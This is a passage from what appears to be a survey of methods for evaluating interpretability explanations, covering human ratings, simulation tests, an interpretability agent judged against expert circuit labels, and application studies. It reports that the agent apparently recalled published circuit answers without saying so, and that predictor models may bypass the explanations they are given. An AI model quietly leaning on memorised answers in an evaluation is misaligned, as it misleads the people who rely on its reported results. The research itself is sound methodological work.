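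The result also varied between parts of the model. For the MLP layers, which process each token separately, gated latents scored 0.40 higher, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.63. For the attention layers and the main stream of activations that runs through the model, the difference was close to zero. Splitting a dataset in enough ways will eventually produce a large difference by chance, so the MLP result needs a new study to confirm it.

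Each latent had only one rater, which let the team cover more latents for the same effort but made it impossible to calculate kappa. There were indirect signs that the raters had different standards. On Gemma, labels varied between raters by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.03), though the evidence was weaker on Pythia (*p* = 0.13). Giving 30 of the latents to a second rater would have added less than a tenth to the work and allowed at least a rough measure of agreement.

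Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated what percentage of an SAE's latents people can interpret. Two of them together examined 30 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. For each latent, they looked at the 20 passages that activated it most, at random passages that activated it less, and at the output tokens it made more likely. To pass, a latent typically had to show a clear pattern in all 20 of the top passages and throughout the weaker ones. The share of latents that passed ranged from 60% to 97% across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, with an average of 80%.

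With only 30 latents per SAE, these percentages are rough. If 24 of 30 latents pass, the result is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 61.4% to 92.3%. A difference between 60% in one layer and 80% in another could easily be luck. The percentages also exclude dead latents, which in this study meant those that did not activate on any of 100,000 inputs. Excluding them is reasonable, but it can matter a lot. If a quarter of an SAE's latents are dead and 80% of the rest are interpretable, only 60% of all its latents are interpretable.

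The confidence interval covers only sampling error, not mistakes by the raters, and Kissane and colleagues expected mistakes in both directions. Raters can be too confident about a latent that responds to several unrelated things, and they can miss a pattern too abstract to spot in a list of passages. The two authors judged the latents together, so there are no separate ratings from which to estimate how often either mistake happened.

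One way to catch such mistakes is to test the written explanation. Kissane and colleagues did this for a latent in a small two-layer model, which they explained as active when "board" would continue a repeated phrase, for example when a text that mentioned a "blackboard" reaches the word "black" again. They wrote a program to flag every such place and compared its results with the latent's activations. Strong activations nearly always fell on flagged places, but some weak ones did not. In a million tokens, the latent was inactive at 68 flagged places, all of which they checked by hand. In these cases "board" was clearly not the next word, often because another repetition in the text pointed more strongly to a different one.

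They also tested a rival explanation, that the latent is active whenever the model predicts the word "board". They wrote a sentence about a student running her fingernails down a chalkboard and cut it off after "chalk". The model gave "board" a high probability, but the latent stayed inactive. When they added an earlier mention of a chalkboard, the latent became active. A rater who had only read the top passages could not have ruled out the rival explanation, since "board" was the likely next word in those passages too. However, tests like this take much longer than rating an explanation, and the team did such case studies for only three latents.

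### Beginners and experts

In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) measured how much ratings depend on who gives them. They had built a system that stores statistics about each part of a network in a structured record, called a Manifestation Unit, and uses these records to answer questions in plain English, such as which parts of an image classifier respond to dogs. Beginners, intermediate users and experts scored the answers on seven five-point scales, including comprehensibility, correctness and trustworthiness.

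Beginners gave higher average scores than experts, at 4.17 against 3.76 for a network that generates faces and 4.40 against 3.75 for an image classifier. The gap was particularly large for the trustworthiness of answers about the classifier, at 4.43 against 3.60. Chouman and colleagues interpret this as appropriate scepticism from people who know more. That is plausible, but each network had only nine raters across the three levels of expertise, so one or two unusually strict experts could explain much of the gap.

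Experts sometimes give higher ratings than novices. In *A Multi-Attribute Latent Space for Visual Analysis of Watches* (2026), experts rated a tool for exploring watch designs 4.4 for interpretability, and novices rated it 3.9. The experts found that the tool's layout matched what they knew about watches, while some novices were confused about why certain designs were close together. The tool is not an explanation of a model, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that expertise can raise a score by making the material easier to follow, or lower it by making errors easier to see. So if students rate one explanation 4.2 and researchers rate another 3.8, the scores do not show that the first explanation is better.

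In the Manifestation Unit study, raters agreed no better than chance as measured by Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. It averaged about −0.02 for the face network and −0.01 for the classifier. Chouman and colleagues argue that the raters still agreed well in practice, because 78% of pairs of scores for the face network and 76% for the classifier were within one point of each other.

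That argument is weak because scores on this scale will often be within one point of each other by chance. Raters who ignored the answers and gave a 5 in 35% of cases, a 4 in 35%, a 3 in 25% and a 2 in 5% would average 4.0, close to the real average. Two such raters would give the same score 31% of the time, compared with 32% for the real raters, and would be within one point of each other about 75% of the time.

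Chouman and colleagues also correctly point out that a constant gap between strict and lenient raters lowers the usual measures of agreement, even if everyone ranks the answers in the same order. But their evidence for a shared order is thin. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement on a ranking to 1 for full agreement, was 0.26 for one network and 0.08 for the other. It also measures whether raters agreed on which of the seven scales deserved high scores, not on which answers were better. A more direct check would be to subtract each rater's average from their scores and measure agreement again. The answers may have been too similar in quality for raters to tell apart, in which case the average of about 4 could still be a fair summary of how much people liked them.

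### Why raters judge plausibility

On one of the seven scales, people rated whether the explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour. This measures faithfulness only if raters can judge it, and they cannot if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Raters can only compare the explanation with their own idea of how a sensible model would reach its output, so even on this scale their ratings measure plausibility.

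Jacovi and Goldberg extend the argument to answer keys that people write in advance, such as lists of the words that should matter in a film review. They point out that a method should be able to explain a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones, but people mark the words that lead to the right answer. If the model went wrong because it relied on an irrelevant word, a faithful attribution will highlight that word and score lower for it. They also cite a 2019 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts trusted explanations too readily.

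It took the experiment with renamed parameters, not just careful reading, to cast doubt on the plausible explanation that Gemma failed to add 2 to the top of its range for `randomNum`.

The argument applies fully when raters see only the input, the output and the explanation. The raters in the two SAE studies also knew when each latent was active, and Kissane and colleagues knew which output tokens it promoted. This evidence about a small part of the model lets a rater reject a description that does not fit, but it is not enough to judge whether the latent mattered to a particular answer. The premise that anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation is also too strong. A researcher who has spent months experimenting on one circuit may know enough to judge someone else's explanation of it without understanding the rest of the model.

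Ratings are the right way to measure whether people find an explanation clear. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that plausibility and faithfulness serve different purposes. Suppose a bank has to tell applicants why its model refused them a loan, and it is choosing between two wordings of the same attribution. Both wordings make the same claim about the model, so they are equally faithful, and the bank can only learn which is clearer by asking readers.

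Even then, a rating measures whether people feel they understand, which may not match how well they can use the explanation. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), participants practised a task and then took a test. One group got no explanations, one got actionable explanations, and one got placebic explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. The actionable group made the smallest errors in the test, averaging 2.52 per selection, against 2.87 with no explanations and 3.05 with placebic ones. But the groups' satisfaction with the practice session did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.099), so the ratings alone would have given little reason to prefer the actionable explanations. Asking people to predict what the model will do tests understanding more directly.

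### Using experts' explanations as an answer key

If a few researchers understand a circuit well, their published explanation could be used to check the explanations that new methods produce. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tried this with an AI agent that explains circuits. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 example prompts for a task and a list of the components in a circuit that researchers had already found. Most of the components were attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses and ran experiments to test them, repeating this until it settled on a description. Claude then grouped the components that seemed to do the same job.

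The answer key came from published studies of six circuits. Two of the circuits perform the name task that MIB also uses, one in GPT-2 Small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four compare numbers, form acronyms, recall the colours of objects, and track which object is in which box. The circuits have between 8 and 64 attention heads, and the experts had sorted each circuit's components into two to seven groups. Another language model, GPT-5, read each of the agent's descriptions and picked the expert description that matched it best.

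The agent did fairly well by this measure, though it rarely matched the experts completely. However, it did no better overall than a much simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for a description in a single pass. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component and designed its own prompts to test whether its hypotheses held more generally. This extra work didn't count towards its score, which was based only on comparing the final descriptions. A correct match is also weak evidence when there are only a few groups to choose from. If the experts found two groups, a judge picking at random would be right half the time.

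Some of the disagreements came from problems with the experts' labels. The experts had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The experts may still have been right about the head's role in the one task they described, and 42% is far more than chance would give in a long passage. But the label leaves out much of what the head does, and an evaluator who treated it as the truth would have marked down an agent for noticing this. Several heads in the circuit that tracks boxes also did not consistently behave as the experts had described.

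The agent may also have known the answers already. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for the name task without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific heads by layer and number, with the roles that the original researchers had given them. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. Claude's knowledge of the circuit would have been easy to overlook because, during the experiments, it never mentioned recognising the task, most of its descriptions did not use the published terms, and its answers contained mistakes. For the circuit that tracks boxes, Claude did not claim to know the published work, but it could guess a similar algorithm from the task alone.

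To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced its experimental results with noise:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The scores of both systems fell sharply once α rose above 0.7, so they must have been using the evidence. If Claude had only been reciting the published circuit, its score should have stayed high even at α = 1, where the results are pure noise. Below 0.7 the scores hardly changed. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may have detected the real pattern through moderate noise.

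An evaluator can reduce this problem by choosing circuits that were unpublished when the model was trained. Otherwise, it helps to ask the model for its descriptions without any experiments and report the score for those descriptions as a baseline.

Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no expert explanations. If two attention heads really do the same job, it should be possible to exchange them without changing the model's output much. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to (the KQ weights) and another that determines what information it passes on (the OV weights). The test swaps each set in turn between two heads and measures how far the model's predictions for the next token move. The distance between heads *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> is

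*d*(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>) = ½ (√JSD<sub>KQ</sub> + √JSD<sub>OV</sub>)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is 0 when they are identical. Each distance is based on 40 examples of the task.

The silhouette score uses these distances to grade a grouping. Each head's score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. For example, if *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.3, the score is 0.33. The average over all heads is close to 1 if the groups are tight and well separated, and negative if heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own. The table gives the results for the five tasks that Haklay and colleagues report.

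| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent (average) | Single-pass system (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groupings scored higher than random ones on every task, which is some evidence that the score measures something real. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree better with the experts' groupings. There was almost no correlation on the name task in Pythia-160M, whose circuit has the doubtful previous-token head. The score is also useful for choosing between the agent's runs, since their results varied a lot. The agent's best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the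 experts' grouping.

Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept, and it has clear limits. It covers only attention heads. Two heads in different layers might do the same job on activations in different formats. Swapping them would then disrupt the model and make them look unrelated. More importantly, the score measures only how well the agent groups the heads, not how well it describes the groups. If the agent sorted the heads perfectly but attached every description to the wrong group, it would get the same score as if the descriptions were right.

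## Testing whether an explanation lets people predict the model

A simulation test measures how well people understand a model after studying an explanation of it. Participants write down the output they expect, and the researcher compares it with what the model produced. This is stricter than asking for a rating because predictions can be checked against the model's output, even if nobody knows why the model produced it.

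A rater who finds a false explanation convincing will give it a high score, but will probably predict the model wrongly in a simulation test. For example, a programmer who blames Gemma's wrong range for `randomNum` on a mistake in addition would expect the same wrong range after the parameters are renamed. The renaming experiment by Karvonen and colleagues shows that this prediction would usually be wrong.

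### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output on a new input, which tests whether they have a general picture of the model. They might study Gemma's answers about several functions, with explanations, and then predict the range it gives for a function they have not seen. In counterfactual simulation, participants see one input with its output and an explanation, and predict the output after an edit to the input, such as renaming the parameters. This tests whether they know what that particular output depended on.

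It is easy to run either test badly. A careful researcher will use most of these controls:

- Include a group that sees the same inputs and outputs without explanations. The uplift is the difference in accuracy between the groups, so 80% with explanations is unimpressive if people get 78% without them.
- Use new inputs for the test. LIME, a method that approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum, shows the model's predicted probability next to the weights. Anyone who sees that explanation for a test input can just read off the answer.
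- Hide the explanations during a forward test. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, imagine an attribution that encodes nothing except the model's output. People could predict perfectly with it and learn nothing about how the model works.
- Balance the items. If the model is right 95% of the time, a participant who ignores the explanation and solves the task will score 95%. With equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, that strategy scores 50%. In a counterfactual test, half of the edits should change the output, so that always answering "no change" does not work either.
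- Make participants answer every item. Otherwise, an explanation that covers only a few inputs can look very accurate.
- Give another group an uninformative explanation, in case people simply pay more attention when they have something extra to look at.

A balanced test takes half of its items from the model's mistakes, even if the model is rarely wrong. The score is therefore good for comparing explanations, but it does not estimate how often people would predict the model correctly in ordinary use.

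### Which explanations helped

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) were the first to combine new test items, a baseline without explanations, balanced data and forced answers. They tested 32 students, some of them twice, and collected 2,166 predictions about two small neural networks. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to classify people's incomes as above or below $50,000.

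The students used one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchor, Decision Boundary, Prototype, or a composite of those four. Anchor gives a rule such as "if this word is present, the output will almost certainly stay the same". Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits, the last of which flips the output. Prototype shows the stored example that the model scores as most similar to the input.

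Only two results were clearly positive. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20), and Prototype raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 18). No method clearly helped with film reviews. The composite explanations did not clearly help anywhere, although students gave them some of the highest ratings.

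Even the two positive results are not very secure. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one of them would look significant by chance even if no explanation helped. Colin and colleagues also point out that every student predicted first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement could be practice. This criticism is fair, but practice should have helped with every method, and most methods showed little or no gain.

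One of the failures shows why a true explanation of one output may not help with another. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Anchor's rule depended on the word "bittersweet", which the edit removed, so the rule no longer applied. After students had seen explanations from the various methods, only 7 of their 13 predictions were right.

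Hase and Bansal also had students rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. The ratings did not predict who would get the next answer right. For film reviews, raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for census data was almost the same. There could still be a modest relationship, but a higher rating does not guarantee better predictions.

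Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, had people predict the activations of single units in an image classifier instead of its final output. They were testing feature visualisations, which are synthetic images made by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Supporters of the method believed that these images isolate what causes a unit to activate. Photographs seem less precise because dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so a viewer cannot tell which of them the unit responds to.

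In each trial, participants saw nine reference images for a unit and two copies of a new photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place. They had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each condition had 50 participants, who each completed 18 main trials. Participants whose reference images were synthetic were right 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images did equally well, at 66% to 67%.

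People who saw no reference images still scored 60%. They could often guess which part of a photograph would matter to a classifier. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered scored 63%, and people who saw the synthetic images did only about 4 points better than this rule, which ignores the unit. The participants were probably not just careless, because two of the researchers took the same test and did only 1 to 6 points better. However, the margins of error were about 3 to 5 points for each group, so the study could have missed a small advantage of synthetic images over photographs.

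### When heat maps helped, and whether faithfulness scores predicted it

Colin and colleagues tested heat maps on a larger scale, with 1,150 people online. After screening, they analysed data from about 240 people in each of three scenarios, with different people in each condition. In one scenario, the model was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In another, it distinguished two families of leaves, which few laypeople can do. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when it would go wrong.

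Participants studied five images with the model's output for each. In most conditions, they also saw a heat map for each image. They then predicted the model's outputs for seven new images, shown without heat maps, and repeated the task twice with other images. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds, for three of the six attribution methods. Bold figures are significantly higher than those for no explanation.

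| What participants saw | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Uninformative heat map | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Saliency (the gradient for each pixel) | 65.6 | **84.8** | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | **74.0** | **85.0** | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM (a coarse map of important regions) | **82.5** | 82.6 | 53.7 |

The same method could be very useful in one scenario and useless in another. Grad-CAM produced a 21-point gain for huskies and wolves, where the heat maps could show at a glance that the model was using the snow. For foxes, it did slightly worse than no explanation, and none of the six methods helped. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a method's result on one problem will hold for others.

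Colin and colleagues then checked whether a faithfulness score could have predicted these results. They used Deletion, which removes the highest-ranked pixels step by step and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls, much like comprehensiveness for text. Deletion predicted the results poorly. In both scenarios where heat maps helped, some of the methods with the best Deletion scores were among the least useful to people. Six methods per scenario are too few to show that usefulness falls as faithfulness rises, but the result is a good reason not to use the score in place of a test with people.

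Colin and colleagues prefer the explanation that a heat map shows which parts of an image affected the model's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If a model relies on snow, people can predict its output once they know that the background mattered. Knowing that the ears mattered helps much less with two kinds of fox, because both have ears and the difference may be in their shape. Consistent with this, heat maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. This evidence is only suggestive, because the fox scenario differed from the others in many ways.

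### How many participants a test needs

The wide intervals in these studies come from having too few participants or too few answers for the size of the effect. A researcher can estimate the required number in advance. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the expected accuracy without explanations and *p*<sub>2</sub> the accuracy with them. The number of independent answers needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

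The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the true improvement is as large as expected. For a rise from 60% to 70%, *n* is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 353.

Answers from the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task or try harder. The intra-person correlation, ρ, measures how similar one person's answers are. If each person gives *m* answers, the researcher has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 answers each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs 353 × 1.95, or about 688 answers, which takes 35 people.

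The correlation is worth measuring in a small pilot study, since a value of 0.2 instead of 0.05 would raise the number of people needed per group to 85. Doubling the test length to 40 answers reduces that number only from 35 to 27, and tired participants may give worse answers. The size of the expected improvement matters most. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take about 143 people per group.

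Colin and colleagues tested 30 people per condition and collected 21 answers from each, or 630 answers per condition. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, these are equivalent to about 315 independent answers, which is nearly enough to detect a rise from 60% to 70% but far too few to detect a rise of 5 points. They also compared several methods with the same baseline, which requires a stricter significance threshold. With six methods and a threshold of 5% divided by six, a researcher would need about 54 people per group instead of 35 to detect the 10-point rise.

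All these figures are for a fixed set of test inputs. If everyone answers the same 20 questions, recruiting more people gives a more precise result for those questions, but not necessarily for others. To account for this, Hase and Bansal resampled both the people and the test items when they calculated their intervals. A researcher can also give different participants different inputs, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with ten sets of images.

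Recruiting 35 people per group is affordable if laypeople can do the task. Colin and colleagues paid participants $1.40 for a session of five to eight minutes, so paying two groups of 35 at that rate would cost $98. Cost is a bigger obstacle when the explanation is meant for experts.

### Explanations in words

When a language model explains an answer, the explanation often implies how the model will answer other questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, used these implications to test explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says that penguins cannot, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, regardless of whether its claim about birds is true.

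The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes several new questions that the explanation might help with.
2. People read the original question, answer and explanation, and infer what the model would answer to each new question. They set aside any question that the explanation does not settle.
3. The model answers the new questions.
4. The researcher calculates precision, the share of the remaining questions on which the inferred answer matches the model's.

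Suppose people use an explanation to infer the model's answers to six of ten questions and set the other four aside. If five of the six inferences are correct, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 83%. Because people can set questions aside, a very narrow explanation might have high precision. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure generality, which is higher when people can infer the model's answers to more varied questions.

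Precision was about 80% on a set of yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was sensible, so a rater would have had little reason to mark it down.

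Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible the explanations were. The correlation between plausibility and precision was only 0.01 to 0.02, even though different raters' plausibility scores correlated at nearly 0.4. This is stronger evidence that ratings cannot replace a simulation test than Hase and Bansal's earlier result.

The 80% is harder to interpret, because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people would do without the explanations. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so someone who always predicted the correct answer would have been right about 76% of the time on those questions. The new questions may have been easier or harder, but going from 76% to 80% would not be much of an improvement. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures this baseline by having people and language models make predictions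 both before and after they see the explanations.

Yes-or-no questions also make prediction unusually simple. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model explains that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that its summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the exact wording. One option, suggested by Chen and colleagues, is to mix the model's real output with fake ones and have people pick out the real one. The fakes need to conflict with the explanation, or it won't help people reject them.

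### Measuring the gain with language models as predictors

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is the largest of these tests, but its predictors are language models, not people. Mayne and colleagues turned seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, into yes-or-no questions or choices between two actions. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. In most of the datasets, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two details, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Five language models, including four of the 18, saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, both with and without seeing its explanation.

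Let *A*<sub>0</sub> be the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *A*<sub>1</sub> their accuracy with it. The normalised simulatability gain is

NSG = (*A*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>0</sub>)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that the explanations achieved. A negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse. For Gemma-3-27B, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 81.1%, which is 10.1 of a possible 29.0 percentage points, or a gain of 35%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

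The gain varied widely by topic. It was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, where explanations from Gemma-3-12B made predictions considerably worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved, contrary to that principle. For each of the ten models examined this way, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

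Some of the 35% gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors, so it does not mean that the explanation accounts for 35% of the model's reasoning. When a model's answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Stronger predictors also gained less. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points for Qwen3-32B but by only 5 for Gemini 3 Flash, which was already right 79% of the time without explanations. An NSG is therefore only comparable with others that use the same predictors and questions. Karvonen and colleagues found no gain from untrained models' explanations in their experiments with AI predictors.

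Language models make the test much cheaper, and some evidence suggests that they can stand in for people. Chen and colleagues found that, on the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's inferences agreed with people's almost as well as people's agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.49 against 0.50). But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can bypass the explanation. For instance, it might answer the new question itself and predict that the other model would give the same answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) explicitly instructs its predictor not to do this, but the predictor may not comply.

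### Good predictions from bad explanations, and the reverse

People can also predict a model's outputs from what they already know, without using the explanation. Colin and colleagues reduced this risk by showing equal numbers of right and wrong outputs for the animals, and by choosing leaves that laypeople could not classify by shape. A group without explanations shows how well people predict from prior knowledge alone, but it does not fully solve the problem. An explanation may simply remind people of relevant facts, which helps them solve the task and therefore predict an accurate model. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for simulation tests, makes the same point about methods that use no information about the model's internals. It tests on inputs that differ systematically from the examples, so that familiarity with the examples helps less.

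A more fundamental limit is that an explanation can pass the test by summarising behaviour well while misdescribing the mechanism. Suppose someone claims that Gemma treats any parameter called `max` as an upper limit because one attention head copies the number into the answer. If the claim about behaviour is right, people will predict Gemma's mistakes well, even if that head has nothing to do with them. We would have to experiment on the head itself to find the error.

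Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The borrowed explanations gave a gain of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own. The difference was consistent across all five model families, and Mayne and colleagues see it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. But most of the gain was available without that knowledge, since one model cannot observe what happens inside another. A high score is therefore good evidence that an explanation is useful for predicting behaviour, but rather weak evidence that it describes how the model reached its answer.

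A true explanation can also fail because it is too complex. A printout of every calculation in a model is an extreme example. Colin and colleagues found that simpler heat maps were more useful for images of huskies and wolves, but they found no clear pattern for images of leaves. Longer explanations from language models may also be less useful. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, explanations of about 135 words improved predictions more than the models' full reasoning, which averaged 722 words.

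If an explanation does not improve people's predictions, the researcher should try a shorter version or give participants more practice before concluding that it is false. The researcher can also give the same explanation to a strong language model. If the language model's predictions improve, the explanation probably contains useful information in a form that people cannot use.

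## Testing whether explanations help people do their work

Most people who use an AI model at work need to decide whether to act on its output. They can see the output, so they don't need to predict it. An application study gives people such a decision and measures how much an explanation improves it. The most realistic of these studies have real users do their real work, which is the application-grounded level of Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme. Many others recruit laypeople to make the decision.

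### Four conditions

Suppose a software company wants to know whether explanations help its programmers decide whether a code change contains a bug. It has several hundred old changes and knows which ones caused problems. An AI model labels each change "bug" or "no bug", and an attribution method highlights the lines that most influenced the label. A full study has four conditions, shown here with invented results.

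| Condition | Correct decisions (invented) |
|---|---|
| Programmer alone | 65% |
| AI alone | 80% |
| Programmer with the AI's label | 76% |
| Programmer with the AI's label and the explanation | 77% |

Programmers with explanations did 12 points better than programmers working alone, but 11 of those points came from seeing the label. Only the last two rows isolate the effect of the explanation, because they differ only in the highlighting. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calls this difference in average accuracy the behavioural value of the explanation.

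The other rows are still useful. The row for programmers working alone shows whether the AI helps at all, and the row for the AI alone shows whether the programmers add anything. In this example they don't, and the company would make fewer mistakes by accepting every label. It might still want a person to make the decision for legal or safety reasons.

For a fair comparison, the researcher should assign programmers to conditions at random and draw the changes for every condition from the same set. Anything else on the screen, such as the model's confidence, has to appear both with and without the explanation. Simulation tests often use equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, but an application study should include the AI's mistakes about as often as they occur in practice. If mistakes are rare, the researcher can include extra ones and correct for this when calculating the average.

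It also helps to record how often people follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *r* the share of its right labels that people follow, and *w* the share of its wrong labels that they follow. For a decision with two options,

accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

Suppose that programmers without explanations follow 85% of the right labels and 60% of the wrong ones. With *a* at 0.8, their accuracy is 0.68 + 0.08, or 76%. With explanations, they follow 90% of the right labels and 75% of the wrong ones, and their accuracy is 0.72 + 0.05, or 77%. The explanations made them follow the AI more often, including when it was wrong, which is called over-reliance, but didn't help them tell right labels from wrong ones. Accuracy rose slightly because the AI was usually right. If the AI were right less than 75% of the time, the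 same explanations would lower accuracy.

### When a simplified task misleads

A simulation test is cheaper than an application study, and could stand in for one if the same explanation did best in both. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed participants 24 photographs of meals, with a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was designed to be wrong on a quarter of the meals. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised. One group of 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, and another group of 102 judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's help.

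In the prediction task, people were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. Among people who judged the meals themselves, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients. They did about equally well with either explanation when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they gave the right answer only 48% of the time with ingredients listed, compared with 63% when shown similar meals. Accuracy in the prediction task did not reveal this difference, and most people making the real decision preferred the explanation that made them worse at catching errors.

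Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people pay more attention to explanations in the prediction task. They have to study an explanation to predict the AI from it, but someone judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. In a follow-up, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. Thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations more closely. Researchers studying how people use explanations at work should therefore be careful about asking them to think aloud.

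The study also had all the conditions needed to isolate the effect of explanations. People were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with the AI's recommendation, and 74% with both a recommendation and an explanation. The 6-point gain from explanations was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02), but only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations, and the test seems to have treated all 2,016 answers as independent. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.05, *p* would be about 0.12. Reassuringly, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Even with explanations, people did no better than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time.

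### Heat maps and similar images

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople to decide whether an image classifier had labelled a picture correctly. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence. Most also saw one of four additions:

- a heat map from Grad-CAM;
- a heat map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label;
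- a heat map from a separate model that highlights the main object in any picture and takes no account of the classifier;
- the three most similar training images with the same label.

The table shows the percentage of correct decisions. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the pictures in the pool. Half of these misclassified pictures were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to fool the classifier.

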